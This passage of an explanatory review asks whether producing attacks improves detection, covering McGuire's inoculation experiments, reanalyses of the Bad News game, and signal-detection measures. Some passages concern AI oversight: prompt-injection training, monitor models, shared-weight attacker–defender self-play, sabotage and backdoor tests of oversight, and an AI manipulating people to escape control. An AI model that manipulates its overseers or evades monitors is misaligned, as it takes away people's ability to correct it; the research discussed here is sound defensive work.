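# Whether generating attacks makes people and AI models better at detecting them

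## The question and how detection is measured

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s to explain how people come to resist persuasion. According to the theory, just as a vaccine carrying a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one, a weakened argument, delivered with a warning and a refutation, should prepare a person for stronger arguments later. Psychologists call the inoculation passive when people only read or watch the material, and active when they produce some of it themselves. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied active inoculation to online misinformation, for instance in Bad News, a browser game in which players take the role of a fake news creator. Some of these researchers report that people are harder to manipulate after they have practised producing manipulative content.

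If that is right, it matters beyond headlines. An attack, in the broad sense, is content or an action meant to deceive, manipulate or get past a check. Besides headlines, this includes phishing emails, bugs that programmers plant on purpose, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file in the hope that an AI model will read and obey them. AI developers need defences against all of these. They train models to withstand attacks, and they use some models as monitors, which read another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flag suspected attacks. They also rely on human overseers, who review what a system does and can stop or correct it.

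*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the premise that today's models depend on human judgements for their training, and that limited attention, biases and moral blind spots can put systematic errors into those judgements. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives two reasons why people must be able to spot manipulation by an AI. Human overseers who miss it will reward it during training, and an AI might escape human control by manipulating people into helping. The post proposes training one AI to persuade people of falsehoods, having a second AI work out which techniques the first used, and teaching those techniques to the overseers and to a specialised detector model.

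Under this plan, the overseers study attacks made by a machine and never manipulate anybody themselves. The plan misses any benefit that comes from producing attacks, but if the whole benefit comes from seeing attacks and learning how they work, nobody needs to practise deceiving. The plan also carries a risk. One commenter on the post found its comparison with gain-of-function research on viruses rather apt, because any technique the project discovered would also be available to criminals and autocrats.

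(A training method called inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe, is a different thing with a similar name: developers explicitly request an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model picks up less of it.)

### Four ingredients

Suppose a company runs a workshop on fraudulent invoices. The trainer warns the staff that criminals are targeting the firm, then shows them a dozen fakes. Each person writes a fake, and the trainer explains which details would have given it away. A month later, the staff who attended catch more fakes than colleagues who didn't. The company can't tell from this result how much writing fakes helped, because the warning, the examples and the feedback could each have improved detection too.

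A warning alone may make people look harder, or it may only make them less trusting. Examples show what fakes look like. Feedback corrects mistakes, and a trainer can give it to people who only sort invoices and never write a fake one. Writing fakes matters in its own right only if it adds something to warnings, examples and feedback. Perhaps a writer must decide which details make a fake convincing, and so attends to details that a reader skims. That is a reasonable guess, but a comparison with people who had no training cannot test it.

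Much of the research has this problem. Players of Bad News choose among fake stories, see their follower and credibility scores change in response, and collect badges for manipulation techniques. According to *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), the control groups played either Tetris or no game.

A matched-exposure control isolates the effect of producing attacks. It is a comparison group that sees the same attacks as the producers but makes none. The cleanest version pairs participants. For example, Anna writes a fake invoice, and Ben reads it along with the trainer's comments, after both have received the same warning. If participants are randomly assigned to write or read, and the writers do better across many such pairs, then writing caused the difference. Pairing is needed because producers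 create some of their own examples. A control group that reads a standard set of fakes sees different attacks, possibly better or worse ones, which might explain any gap between the groups. The two groups also need to spend the same amount of time on fakes, because writing an invoice takes longer than reading one and the extra time is extra exposure.

A firm has more reason to find out which part of a course makes it work when one part is slow, costly or risky, and producing attacks is often all three.

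### Detection and resistance

Detection means correctly labelling an item as an attack or as harmless. It differs from resistance, which means that an attack fails to sway or hijack its target, whether or not the target has recognised it. A shopper can see that an advertisement is manipulative and still buy the product. A clerk who never opens attachments will resist a virus attached to an email that the clerk believes is genuine.

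Inoculation research began by studying resistance, because McGuire wanted to protect people's attitudes against later attempts to change them. The newer misinformation studies mostly ask people to rate headlines for reliability or manipulativeness, which is closer to detection. Research on training AI models against attacks also tends to measure resistance, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an account of training models against prompt injection, includes a sample conversation in which a model encounters a hidden instruction to upload private data. The model's reasoning describes the instruction as weird and injected, and the model ignores it. This shows detection, but the attack success rate would have been the same if the model had continued its task without noticing the instruction.

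A monitor's only job is to label possible attacks. Evidence that attack training makes a model harder to hijack is therefore only indirect evidence that the same training would produce a good monitor. A person's skill at judging headlines is equally indirect evidence of what that person will believe or do under pressure.

### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

A measure of detection should count both the attacks that someone catches and the genuine items they wrongly reject. As Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*, people can catch more false stories by becoming better at telling true from false, or by becoming more sceptical of everything, in which case they also reject more true stories.

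Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It grew out of work on perception and radar, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its later uses. The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence, which here can be thought of as how suspicious the item seems. Attacks seem more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some harmless items look odd. The judge picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and calls everything above it an attack. The hit rate, H, is the share of attacks that the judge calls attacks, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the judge calls attacks.

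Lowering the criterion raises both H and F, so neither of them measures skill by itself. To get at skill, one first converts each proportion into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.524 and z(30%) is about −0.524. The two measures are then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is the difference between how suspicious attacks and harmless items seem to the judge on average, in standard deviations, and it is 0 if the judge cannot tell them apart. The second measures response bias. It is negative when the judge leans towards calling things attacks, positive when the judge leans towards calling them harmless, and 0 when there is no leaning either way.

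A person with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30% has z-scores of 0.524 and −0.524, so d', the difference between them, is about 1.05, and c is 0. If a course makes this person more suspicious without teaching them anything, and the criterion drops by half a standard deviation, both z-scores rise by 0.5, to 1.024 and −0.024. These correspond to a hit rate of about 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 49%, but d' is still about 1.05 because the difference between the z-scores hasn't changed. A course that improved detection, bringing the person to 80% and 20%, would raise d' to about 1.68.

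| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Correct on a test with attacks only | Correct on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| More suspicious | 85% | 49% | 1.05 | −0.5 | 85% | 68% |
| Better at telling them apart | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

On a test that contains only attacks, the course in suspicion produces the best scores. Someone who called every item an attack would score even higher, at 100%.

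Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake". The same mistake can easily occur when measuring AI oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes one measure of a company's oversight in which testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors, then report the percentage of these subversive actions that the company's oversight systems detect. That percentage is a hit rate, so an oversight system that flagged every action would score 100%.

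Adding harmless items to the test helps, but the percentage of correct answers still mixes skill with bias. In the table, it falls from 70% to 68% for the suspicious person, whose ability has not changed. Wixted gives a more striking example of two imaginary people taking a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, while the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of about 2.

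The measure d' is free of bias only if the suspiciousness of attacks and of harmless items follows bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. Researchers can check it with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. If people rate every item from 1 to 7 for suspiciousness, a researcher can first count only the 7s as "attack", then the 6s and 7s, and so on, working out H and F each time. Plotting H against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A person who grows more suspicious moves along the curve, while better discrimination moves the curve towards the top left corner, where the judge catches every attack and raises no false alarms. The area under the curve is normally between 0.5, for guessing, and 1, for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that a person who sees one attack and one harmless item side by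 side picks out the attack. In the worked example, the area is about 0.77 before training, still 0.77 after the course in suspicion, and 0.88 after the better course.

Short tests make all these numbers rough. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true and two false news items, so each participant's score on the false ones could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A rate of 0% or 100% also has an infinite z-score. One common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before calculating the rates.

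Studies also differ in what they count as a "hit". In news studies, a hit is often a true headline that the reader calls true, and a false alarm is a fake headline that the reader calls true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham follow this convention, as do *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) and *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. The cyber hygiene study instead counts a false item called false as a hit. Switching conventions does not change d' but reverses the sign of c. The suspicious person in the table, with a c of −0.5, would have a c of +0.5 in a study that counts true items called true as hits, and the psychologists running it would call the person's answers "conservative".

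### One model in two roles

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can train a model on examples, which roughly amounts to exposure, or by reward, which roughly amounts to feedback. To train on examples, they give the model inputs with the answers they want, such as attacks with suitable refusals, and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. To train by reward, they have the model write its own answers, which a person or program scores, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

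Self-play is training in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. The attacker is rewarded when an attack works and the defender when it fails, so as the defender improves, the attacker has to find new attacks. The two sides can be separate models, as they are at OpenAI. The defender then sees attacks and gets feedback but never writes an attack, so its progress does not show whether writing attacks improves detection.

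The alternative is shared weights, where one model learns both to attack and to defend. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a model this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The model first gets an attacker's instructions and writes a disguised harmful request. It then gets a defender's instructions and answers that request without access to the attacker's private reasoning. The rewards for both roles adjust the same weights, so what the model learns about building attacks could help it defend. This makes the method the closest machine parallel to a person who writes fakes and then has to spot them. Learning to attack could also interfere with learning to defend, because the two roles have opposite goals.

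A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, much as a person who suspects everything never misses an attack. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues have the attacker also write harmless requests that look dangerous, and they penalise the defender for refusing them.

They also compare self-play with training a defender on a fixed set of attacks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of writing attacks, because the self-play model also faces new attacks that change as its defences change. To isolate that effect, a researcher could record every attack the self-play model produces and train a second copy of the model on them, only as a defender and with the same scoring rules. The two models' exposure to attacks would still not be equivalent, because the recorded attacks exploit the first model's weaknesses and the copy may develop different ones.

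## Writing or reading arguments: the inoculation experiments of the 1960s

To test his theory, McGuire needed beliefs that people held firmly and had never heard anyone attack. After much searching, he found them in health advice and called them cultural truisms. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments, reports that more than 75% of the students he tested marked 15 on a 15-point scale to show complete agreement that people should brush their teeth after every meal, or that mental illness is not contagious.

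McGuire thought that people who hold a truism are vulnerable because they see no threat to the belief, and so have no motive to defend it, and because they have never had to defend it, and so have no arguments ready. Inoculation, in the form he called a refutational defence, addresses both problems by presenting opposing arguments, which supply the threat, and refuting them, which gives people material to use later. A supportive defence only gives reasons why the belief is true. McGuire expected people to find these reasons too obvious to need stating and to take little from them.

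In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire used messages of about 600 words each. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The refutational message acknowledged that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on this idea, such as the claim that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities, and then answered them with supposedly factual detail. The supportive message explained that check-ups catch illness early. The attack claimed that modern research was beginning to show that the belief was mistaken. Students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking, and McGuire asked them to underline the crucial clause in each paragraph.

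McGuire and Papageorgis published the first test of the theory in 1961. Students worked through defences of several truisms and read attacks on them two days later. Average belief was 12.62 with neither defence nor attack, and fell to 6.64 when an undefended truism was attacked. When a defended truism was attacked, average belief was about 10.3 after refutational defences and 7.39 after supportive ones. The supportive defences were not significantly better than no defence.

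Before the attack, however, students who had received supportive defences rated the truisms slightly higher (about 14.3) than students who had received refutations (about 13.9). McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. Judging a course by how confident people feel at the end could easily overstate how well it prepared them in the same way.

In 1962 McGuire and Papageorgis tested the effect of a warning separately. Vinson reports that students who knew an attack was coming ended at 11.67, compared with 10.93 for those who did not. The whole gain came from students with supportive defences, and the warning added nothing for those who had already read refutations. The warning apparently supplied the threat that supportive defences lacked.

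### Familiar and unfamiliar arguments

In the experiment with the yearly check-up, where the attack came in the same session, a refutation did not protect against arguments it hadn't mentioned. McGuire found an average belief of 12.16 when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, close to the 12.44 of students who had seen no attack. When the attack used novel arguments, the average was 9.96, about the same as the 9.94 with no defence.

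Another experiment that Vinson reviews had a week's delay and gave a different result. The attack cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73 in students without a defence. Students who had read refutations of arguments not used in the attack ended at 8.70, and those who had read refutations of the arguments it did use did not do significantly better. McGuire explained this by suggesting that people forget the details of a refutation but still feel the threat, and so look for arguments of their own.

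Another possible explanation is increased scepticism. McGuire also asked these students to rate how credible they found the arguments in the attack, on a scale with a maximum of 70. The average rating was 53.69 among students without a defence, 45.20 after refutations of the same arguments and 46.52 after refutations of different ones. So the students had become more sceptical even of arguments that nobody had answered for them. They did not rate any sound arguments for comparison, so this may have been plain suspicion.

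### Writing did worse, with one exception

McGuire and Papageorgis also varied how much the students did for themselves. Some read a defence, and some of these underlined it as well. Others wrote their own, with or without an outline to guide them. Vinson gives the averages for each version:

| Defence | Right after the defence | After an attack two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read a refutation | 14.34 | 11.51 |
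| Read and underlined a refutation | 14.13 | 11.13 |
| Wrote a refutation from an outline | 13.71 | 9.19 |
| Wrote a refutation without an outline | 13.46 | 9.46 |
| Read supporting arguments | 14.62 | 7.47 |
| Read and underlined supporting arguments | 14.16 | 7.63 |
| Wrote supporting arguments from an outline | 14.38 | 7.94 |
| Wrote supporting arguments without an outline | 14.10 | 6.53 |
| No defence | – | 6.64 |

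Students who read refutational defences averaged 11.32 after the attack, and those who wrote them averaged 9.33. The attack lowered undefended beliefs by 5.98 points, so reading prevented about 78% of that loss and writing about 45%. The advantage of reading over writing was statistically significant across both kinds of defence (p < .001).

Refutations worked better than supporting arguments in both the reading and writing versions, but people who wrote refutations ended about two points below those who read them. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues overlook this difference when they remark in *Sixty Years Later* that the results were the same for both versions.

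The experiment compared a student's weak refutation with a researcher's strong one, so the result doesn't mean that writing is harmful. The writers had a sheet of paper with the truism, a one-sentence argument against it and a space for their reply. The readers had a full essay that already contained the replies. *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968) notes that the writing was poor: about half the students without an outline produced one defensive argument or none, and those with an outline merely reworded it. A matched-exposure control would have given each reader a refutation that another student had written.

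The exception comes from a further experiment, in which McGuire compared writing with reading against attacks that used either the same arguments the students had dealt with or new ones. Reading again worked better against the same arguments, while writing worked better against new ones, and the difference between these two patterns was significant (p < .02). Vinson gives the direction of the results but no averages.

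McGuire had predicted this. He reasoned that a writer who can't find a good reply is left with a troubling argument and a reason to look for answers, while a reader already has an answer and can stop thinking about it. If he was right, the benefit may come from the unanswered argument and not from the writing. A third group that read the one-sentence argument, with no refutation to read or write, would have helped settle this. McGuire also found that writing a refutation and also reading one helped more against the same arguments than against different ones.

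The experiments that Vinson reviews don't support the claim that writing works better than reading in the long run. In the one with published averages for both methods, writers were still behind readers after two days. More time alone was not enough for writers to overtake readers in any of the experiments.

The "active" students in McGuire's experiments never wrote attacks. They either defended a truism against an argument they were given or wrote in its favour. Players of Bad News do something close to the opposite, so we can infer little about them from McGuire's results on writing, good or bad.

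### The 2023 replication

Fransen and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 679 students from three Dutch universities, all of whom read their defences. The researchers note that inoculation studies no longer have people write refutations. They chose one old truism, on the benefits of antibiotics, and one new one, on the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence.

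Belief fell by 2.22 points in students without a defence, by 2.40 after supporting arguments and by 1.40 after a refutation. The refutation prevented a little over a third of the fall seen without a defence. This effect (f = .21) was about half the researchers' cautious estimate for the original experiment (f = .43). On antibiotics alone, belief fell by 1.06 after a refutation and by 1.40 without a defence, which was not a significant difference. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the 60-year-old texts may have become less credible.

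People also agree less strongly with the truisms than they once did. As early as 1978, Vinson found that students marked 15 on only 20 of 80 scales. In the Dutch pilot test, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average of 13, and the lowest scored 6.25. The theory's basic result still holds, at least for reading, but the conditions that made it so striking in 1961 are now hard to find.

### People who argue for the other side

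Foster came closer to testing attack generation. In a pilot study, she asked psychology students to write arguments against a set of statements that included McGuire's four truisms. They wrote between two and three arguments per statement on average, which suggests that truisms are less defenceless than McGuire supposed. But some students' views also shifted towards what they had written, and more had shifted a week later. This suggests that writing an attack on a belief can weaken the writer's own hold on it. The pilot can't show whether the students became more resistant to attacks, because nobody attacked their beliefs afterwards and Foster describes no comparison group that answered the questions without writing.

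Psychologists call this kind of task counterattitudinal advocacy, which means arguing for a position one does not hold. Tate reviews earlier research on it in *A Comparison of the Relative Immunizing Effect of Counterattitudinal Advocacy*. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, each participant argued sincerely for an assigned position on one topic and listened to presentations on two others. The speakers changed their minds more than the listeners did on two of the three topics. On the third, where the speakers had improvised less, there was no clear difference. In a 1967 study by Watts, people who had written an essay were more favourable to its position six weeks later, while people who had only read one had drifted back. The writers were also more likely to say that they had since discussed the topic and read about it. McGuire hoped to encourage the same habit of looking for more arguments,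 but here it supported the new position instead of the original belief.

Even expecting to argue can have an effect. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students they would write an essay for either general or specialised college education, and assigned the sides arbitrarily. Before writing, the students judged whether each of ten statements was a valid argument. Greenwald scored their judgements from −10 (entirely in favour of general education) to +10 (entirely in favour of specialised education).

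Students who expected to defend their own view were far apart, averaging −3.87 if they preferred general education and +4.08 if they preferred specialised education. A control group that expected no essay was also divided, at −3.44 and +2.00. Students who expected to argue against their own view averaged 0.00 and +1.70, accepting about as many arguments for one side as for the other.

Their opinions also moved, though unevenly. On a 20-point scale where higher scores favour specialised education, students who preferred general education but expected to argue against it averaged 10.15, compared with 7.57 in the control group. Those who started on the other side hardly differed from their controls, at 13.10 and 13.32. None of the students actually wrote the essay, so composing an argument can't explain the change. Greenwald concluded that taking on the role makes people judge the opposing case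 impartially, which they rarely do otherwise. That may be an improvement, but it isn't evidence that the students got better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because the ten statements were about a matter of opinion and had no answer key. The change was in how far the students leaned towards their own side.

Tate compared writing and reading directly. The students in his experiment opposed a rule that would force undergraduates to live on campus. One group read and underlined an essay in favour of the rule. The other built the same essay by choosing between pairs of words, putting eleven ready-made sentences in order and copying out the result. Both groups then read a message against the rule.

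On a scale from 4 to 28, support for the rule rose from 7.25 to 15.00 among the readers and then fell back to 9.48. Among the writers it went from 8.17 to 14.50 and back to 9.50. Tate had expected writing to change more minds and to make the new opinion harder to dislodge, and neither happened. (By "immunizing" he meant protecting the new opinion, not the one the students started with.)

The experiment has serious weaknesses. The writers composed almost nothing, which may matter given how little the speakers on Janis and King's third topic had improvised. Tate also lost 58 of the 100 people assigned to write, compared with 25 of the 100 assigned to read. Some participants saw through the cover story, and the experimenter had to ask two women to stop telling the others that it was fictitious. Still, the readers and writers saw the same sentences, so the two conditions were more closely matched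 than in any of McGuire's work, and writing had no visible advantage.

### When writing an attack would protect, and when it would convert

None of these researchers had people write an attack on a belief and then tested whether the writers could resist someone else's attack on it. The following is therefore an inference from related experiments.

The risk that writers will persuade themselves depends largely on whether the attack argues for something they could come to believe. Someone who invents an email about a missed parcel knows there is no parcel, but someone who writes a persuasive article against vaccination might be swayed by it, especially if the arguments are new to them. Greenwald suspected that the open-mindedness he found applies mainly to new information, because people have not yet learned any objections to it. If so, the people most at risk of persuading themselves are those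 who hold something like a truism, which McGuire also thought was the easiest kind of belief to attack.

The writer's reason for writing may also matter. Tate discusses a theory that people infer what they believe from their own behaviour. If they have an obvious outside reason for making a statement, such as a large reward, they can treat it as a lie and keep their opinion. A person who writes fake news for a game or a training course has such a reason. This probably helps protect their opinion, but it can't protect it completely, because Greenwald's students knew their side was arbitrary and some changed their opinions anyway.

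The safest arrangement would be to follow the writing with a refutation, since McGuire's theory requires both a threat and an answer, and writing an attack supplies at most the threat. When McGuire gave students a refutation of the attack's arguments after they had read the attack, their belief was 12.31, about as high as when the refutation came first. But when the refutation addressed other arguments, belief was 9.62, slightly below the level with no defence. A trainer who asks people to write their own attacks would therefore have to answer the arguments each person came up with, which a standard debriefing might miss.

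## The Bad News game: better discrimination or more suspicion

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, introduced Bad News with the Dutch media platform DROG. They hoped it would act as a "broad-spectrum vaccine" by teaching techniques that recur in misinformation on any subject, rather than answering particular arguments as McGuire's refutations did. More than a million people have played the game.

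### Fifteen minutes of play

In Bad News, the player starts as an anonymous user of a simulated Twitter and works up to running a fake news empire. The player tries to collect followers and loses if their credibility drops to zero. They earn a badge for using each of six techniques: impersonating people through fake accounts, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling, which here means provoking outrage.

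Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, write that the game encourages players to generate their own content. Players do this mostly by choosing. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, they pick between options, and the most important choice is which of several fake stories to share. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, explain that the game also rewards choices that use the techniques and steers players back when they choose otherwise. The player's task is therefore closer to that of Tate's students, who assembled an essay from ready-made sentences, than to that of Foster's, who had to think up arguments themselves. So even if the game works, composing attacks may not be the reason.

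### The first evaluations

Roozenbeek and van der Linden first evaluated the game in 2019, using an optional survey inside it. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five posts from 1 to 7, played, and then rated the same posts again. The researchers had invented three of the posts, including one claiming that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. The other two, which were true, said that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019.

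Psychologists usually report such results as d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. (d′ is a different statistic, which measures one person's discrimination.) By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Ratings of each fake post fell by a d of at least 0.30, while ratings of the true posts moved by 0.04 or less. Basol and colleagues put the effect on all the fake posts combined at 0.52. However, the players were volunteers, and the study had no control group.

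Basol and colleagues recruited 198 people online and randomly assigned them to play either Bad News or, as a control, Tetris for 15 minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated 18 invented headlines, three for each technique. The average rating fell by 0.45 points among Bad News players and by 0.09 among Tetris players, an effect size of d = 0.60. The effect varied by technique, from 0.14 for polarisation to 0.58 for discrediting opponents.

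Bad News players also became more confident in their ratings than Tetris players did (d = 0.52). This happened only among people whose ratings had moved in the right direction, which Basol and colleagues found encouraging. But all 18 headlines were fake, so lower ratings always counted as an improvement. A player who had become suspicious of everything would also have counted as improved, and may well have felt more confident.

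The participants also rated three true headlines. Basol and colleagues didn't analyse these ratings in the paper and acknowledged that they couldn't say whether the game helped people recognise real news.

### The reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the raw data, including the true headlines. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, and response bias by an index that runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to +1, for someone who calls everything false.

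In the data from Basol and colleagues, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among Bad News players and from 0.70 to 0.71 among Tetris players. Neither change was significant. The bias index rose significantly after Bad News, from 0.07 to 0.24, but not after Tetris, where it went from 0.03 to 0.07. After playing, the Bad News group gave lower ratings to true headlines as well as fake ones.

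The 2019 survey did show better discrimination, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91 (d = 0.17). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the true posts, which players already rated 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. Players gave these posts the top rating 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for the true headlines in the 2020 experiment. People who had followed Brexit in the news for years were unlikely to doubt a post about it after playing for 15 minutes. If the game made players distrust everything, the distrust might have lowered only their ratings of the fake posts, which would look like better discrimination. Because of this ceiling effect, the survey can't show whether players discriminated better or just became more suspicious.

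Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) argue that the game can lower belief in fake news more than belief in true news without improving discrimination. Suppose a reader believes 90% of true headlines and 50% of fake ones, and then becomes more suspicious by half a standard deviation. Under the standard bell-curve model, belief in true headlines falls to 78% and belief in fake ones to 31%. The gap widens from 40 points to 47, but discrimination (d′) stays at 1.28.

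Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled five papers, including one on Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Discrimination improved by a d of 0.17 after the games and by 0.09 in the control groups, and the difference of 0.08 was not significant. The shift towards calling news false was 0.57 after the games and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

The paper's title is too confident in denying any improvement in discrimination. The reported test statistics imply a margin of error of about ±0.3 on the 0.08, so the pooled comparison is compatible with anything from no benefit to a respectable one.

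The pooled figures are also rough because, for three experiments that supplied six of the 13 effects, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham converted an overall test of change across several occasions into d. This conversion produces large numbers and can turn random variation into an apparent gain. In one of these experiments, by Maertens and colleagues in 2021, the area was 0.88 before Bad News and averaged 0.88 afterwards, yet the effect entered the pool as 0.12. The bias effect from the same group entered as 1.40. The simpler comparisons also show added suspicion, but 0.57 is probably too high an estimate of it.

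### Where the suspicion could come from

Players may become more suspicious because they demand more evidence before calling something reliable, or because they now notice signs of manipulation in true and fake news alike. Both changes would produce the same ratings, so the existing data can't distinguish them.

In the first case, players may have learned only that fake news is common. They may have picked this up from the tests themselves, many of which contained far more fake headlines than true ones (18 fake and three true in the 2020 experiment). People who gradually notice that nearly all the headlines are fake have good reason to give lower ratings the second time. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the Tetris players took the same test and their ratings shifted much less. Go Viral! also increased suspicion in tests with equal numbers of true and fake items.

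The second case is a bigger problem for the game's designers, because players could be learning exactly what the game teaches. Reputable newspapers also use emotional language and report on polarised disputes. A 2020 study by Hart and colleagues found highly polarised coverage of COVID-19 in six American newspapers, including *The New York Times*. If a technique appears in both true and false news, spotting it more often lowers trust in both. Seabrooke and colleagues add that the game puts little emphasis on recognising true news, which discrimination also requires.

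The choice of headlines also affects the results. In an experiment Roozenbeek and colleagues published in 2021, people became more suspicious of one set of headlines after playing Bad News (set A, d = 0.39) but hardly more suspicious of another (set B, d = 0.07). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that the true headlines in set B were more obviously true. They later tested 282 Americans with a larger collection of headlines that had circulated online, and Bad News changed neither discrimination nor bias.

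### The Indian studies

One result held up in the reanalysis. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities, using Indian headlines. Participants rated two true and six fake headlines, played Bad News, and then rated eight different ones. After the game, they rated fake headlines lower and true ones higher, which suspicion alone cannot explain. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied their own method to the data, discrimination had still improved (d = 0.45), with only a small shift towards calling news false (d = 0.15).

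The game might work better in India, where fewer people may have encountered this kind of training. Nearly all the other studies used Western participants. But everyone in the Indian study saw the same eight headlines before the game and the same other eight after it. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even without the game, and the study had no control group to check for this.

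Seabrooke and colleagues therefore registered their plan in advance and repeated the study with 150 Indian nationals recruited online. They used the same 16 headlines, but about half the participants rated the sets in the original order and the rest in the reverse order. If one set was easier, that would help one group and hurt the other, and the two effects would roughly cancel.

Discrimination didn't improve. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Bias didn't change significantly either. The results were the same among the three-quarters of participants who could still identify the trolling badge afterwards, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

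The counterbalancing did not, however, confirm that easier headlines caused the original improvement. If they had, the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved as well, and the 76 who saw them in reverse should have got worse. Neither group's discrimination changed significantly. Those in the original order became somewhat more suspicious (d = 0.25), but the statistical evidence for this was weak, and the other group showed no opposite shift. The 2023 result did not reappear, and nobody has shown what caused it.

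In the second study, the headlines were also older, the participants came from an online panel instead of universities, and they could move on from the game after seven and a half minutes. With 150 people, the margin of error on the change in discrimination is about 0.16 either way, which is small enough to rule out an effect of 0.45 in this sample but not one of 0.1.

Seabrooke and colleagues also list the results of earlier experiments. The table gives most of these results for the game by itself, along with the Tetris group from 2020 and Seabrooke and colleagues' own result. A positive number in the last column means people called more news false.

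| Experiment | People | Change in discrimination (d) | Shift towards calling news false (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey inside the game, 2019 | About 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 2020 experiment, Bad News group | 96 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 2020 experiment, Tetris group | 102 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021, set A | 480 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021, set B | 480 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
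| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022, second experiment, set A | 968 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022, second experiment, set B | 968 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Iyengar and colleagues, 2023, India | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Leder and colleagues, 2024, group without feedback exercises | Part of 2,558 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Indian study with counterbalanced headlines | 150 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

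Across the ten Bad News results, the median is 0.08 for discrimination and 0.27 for suspicion. The 2023 result from India is far from the rest.

Two further studies on the list had opposite results. Graham and colleagues, working with 353 Canadian undergraduates and a control group, found more suspicion and no better discrimination. Axelsson and colleagues tested 516 Swedish pupils aged 16 to 19, whose average area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues give the Swedish effect as 0.06 and call it negligible, but that number doesn't fit the averages. If the scores were spread about as widely as in the other studies, a rise of 0.04 would be a d of about 0.2. The Swedish study had no control group and used the same items twice, so some of the rise may be due to practice.

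### Why the syntheses disagree

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall, the opposite of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's conclusion. In its main plot, as Stafford describes it, the inoculated participants' ROC curve bows further towards the top left corner along its full length.

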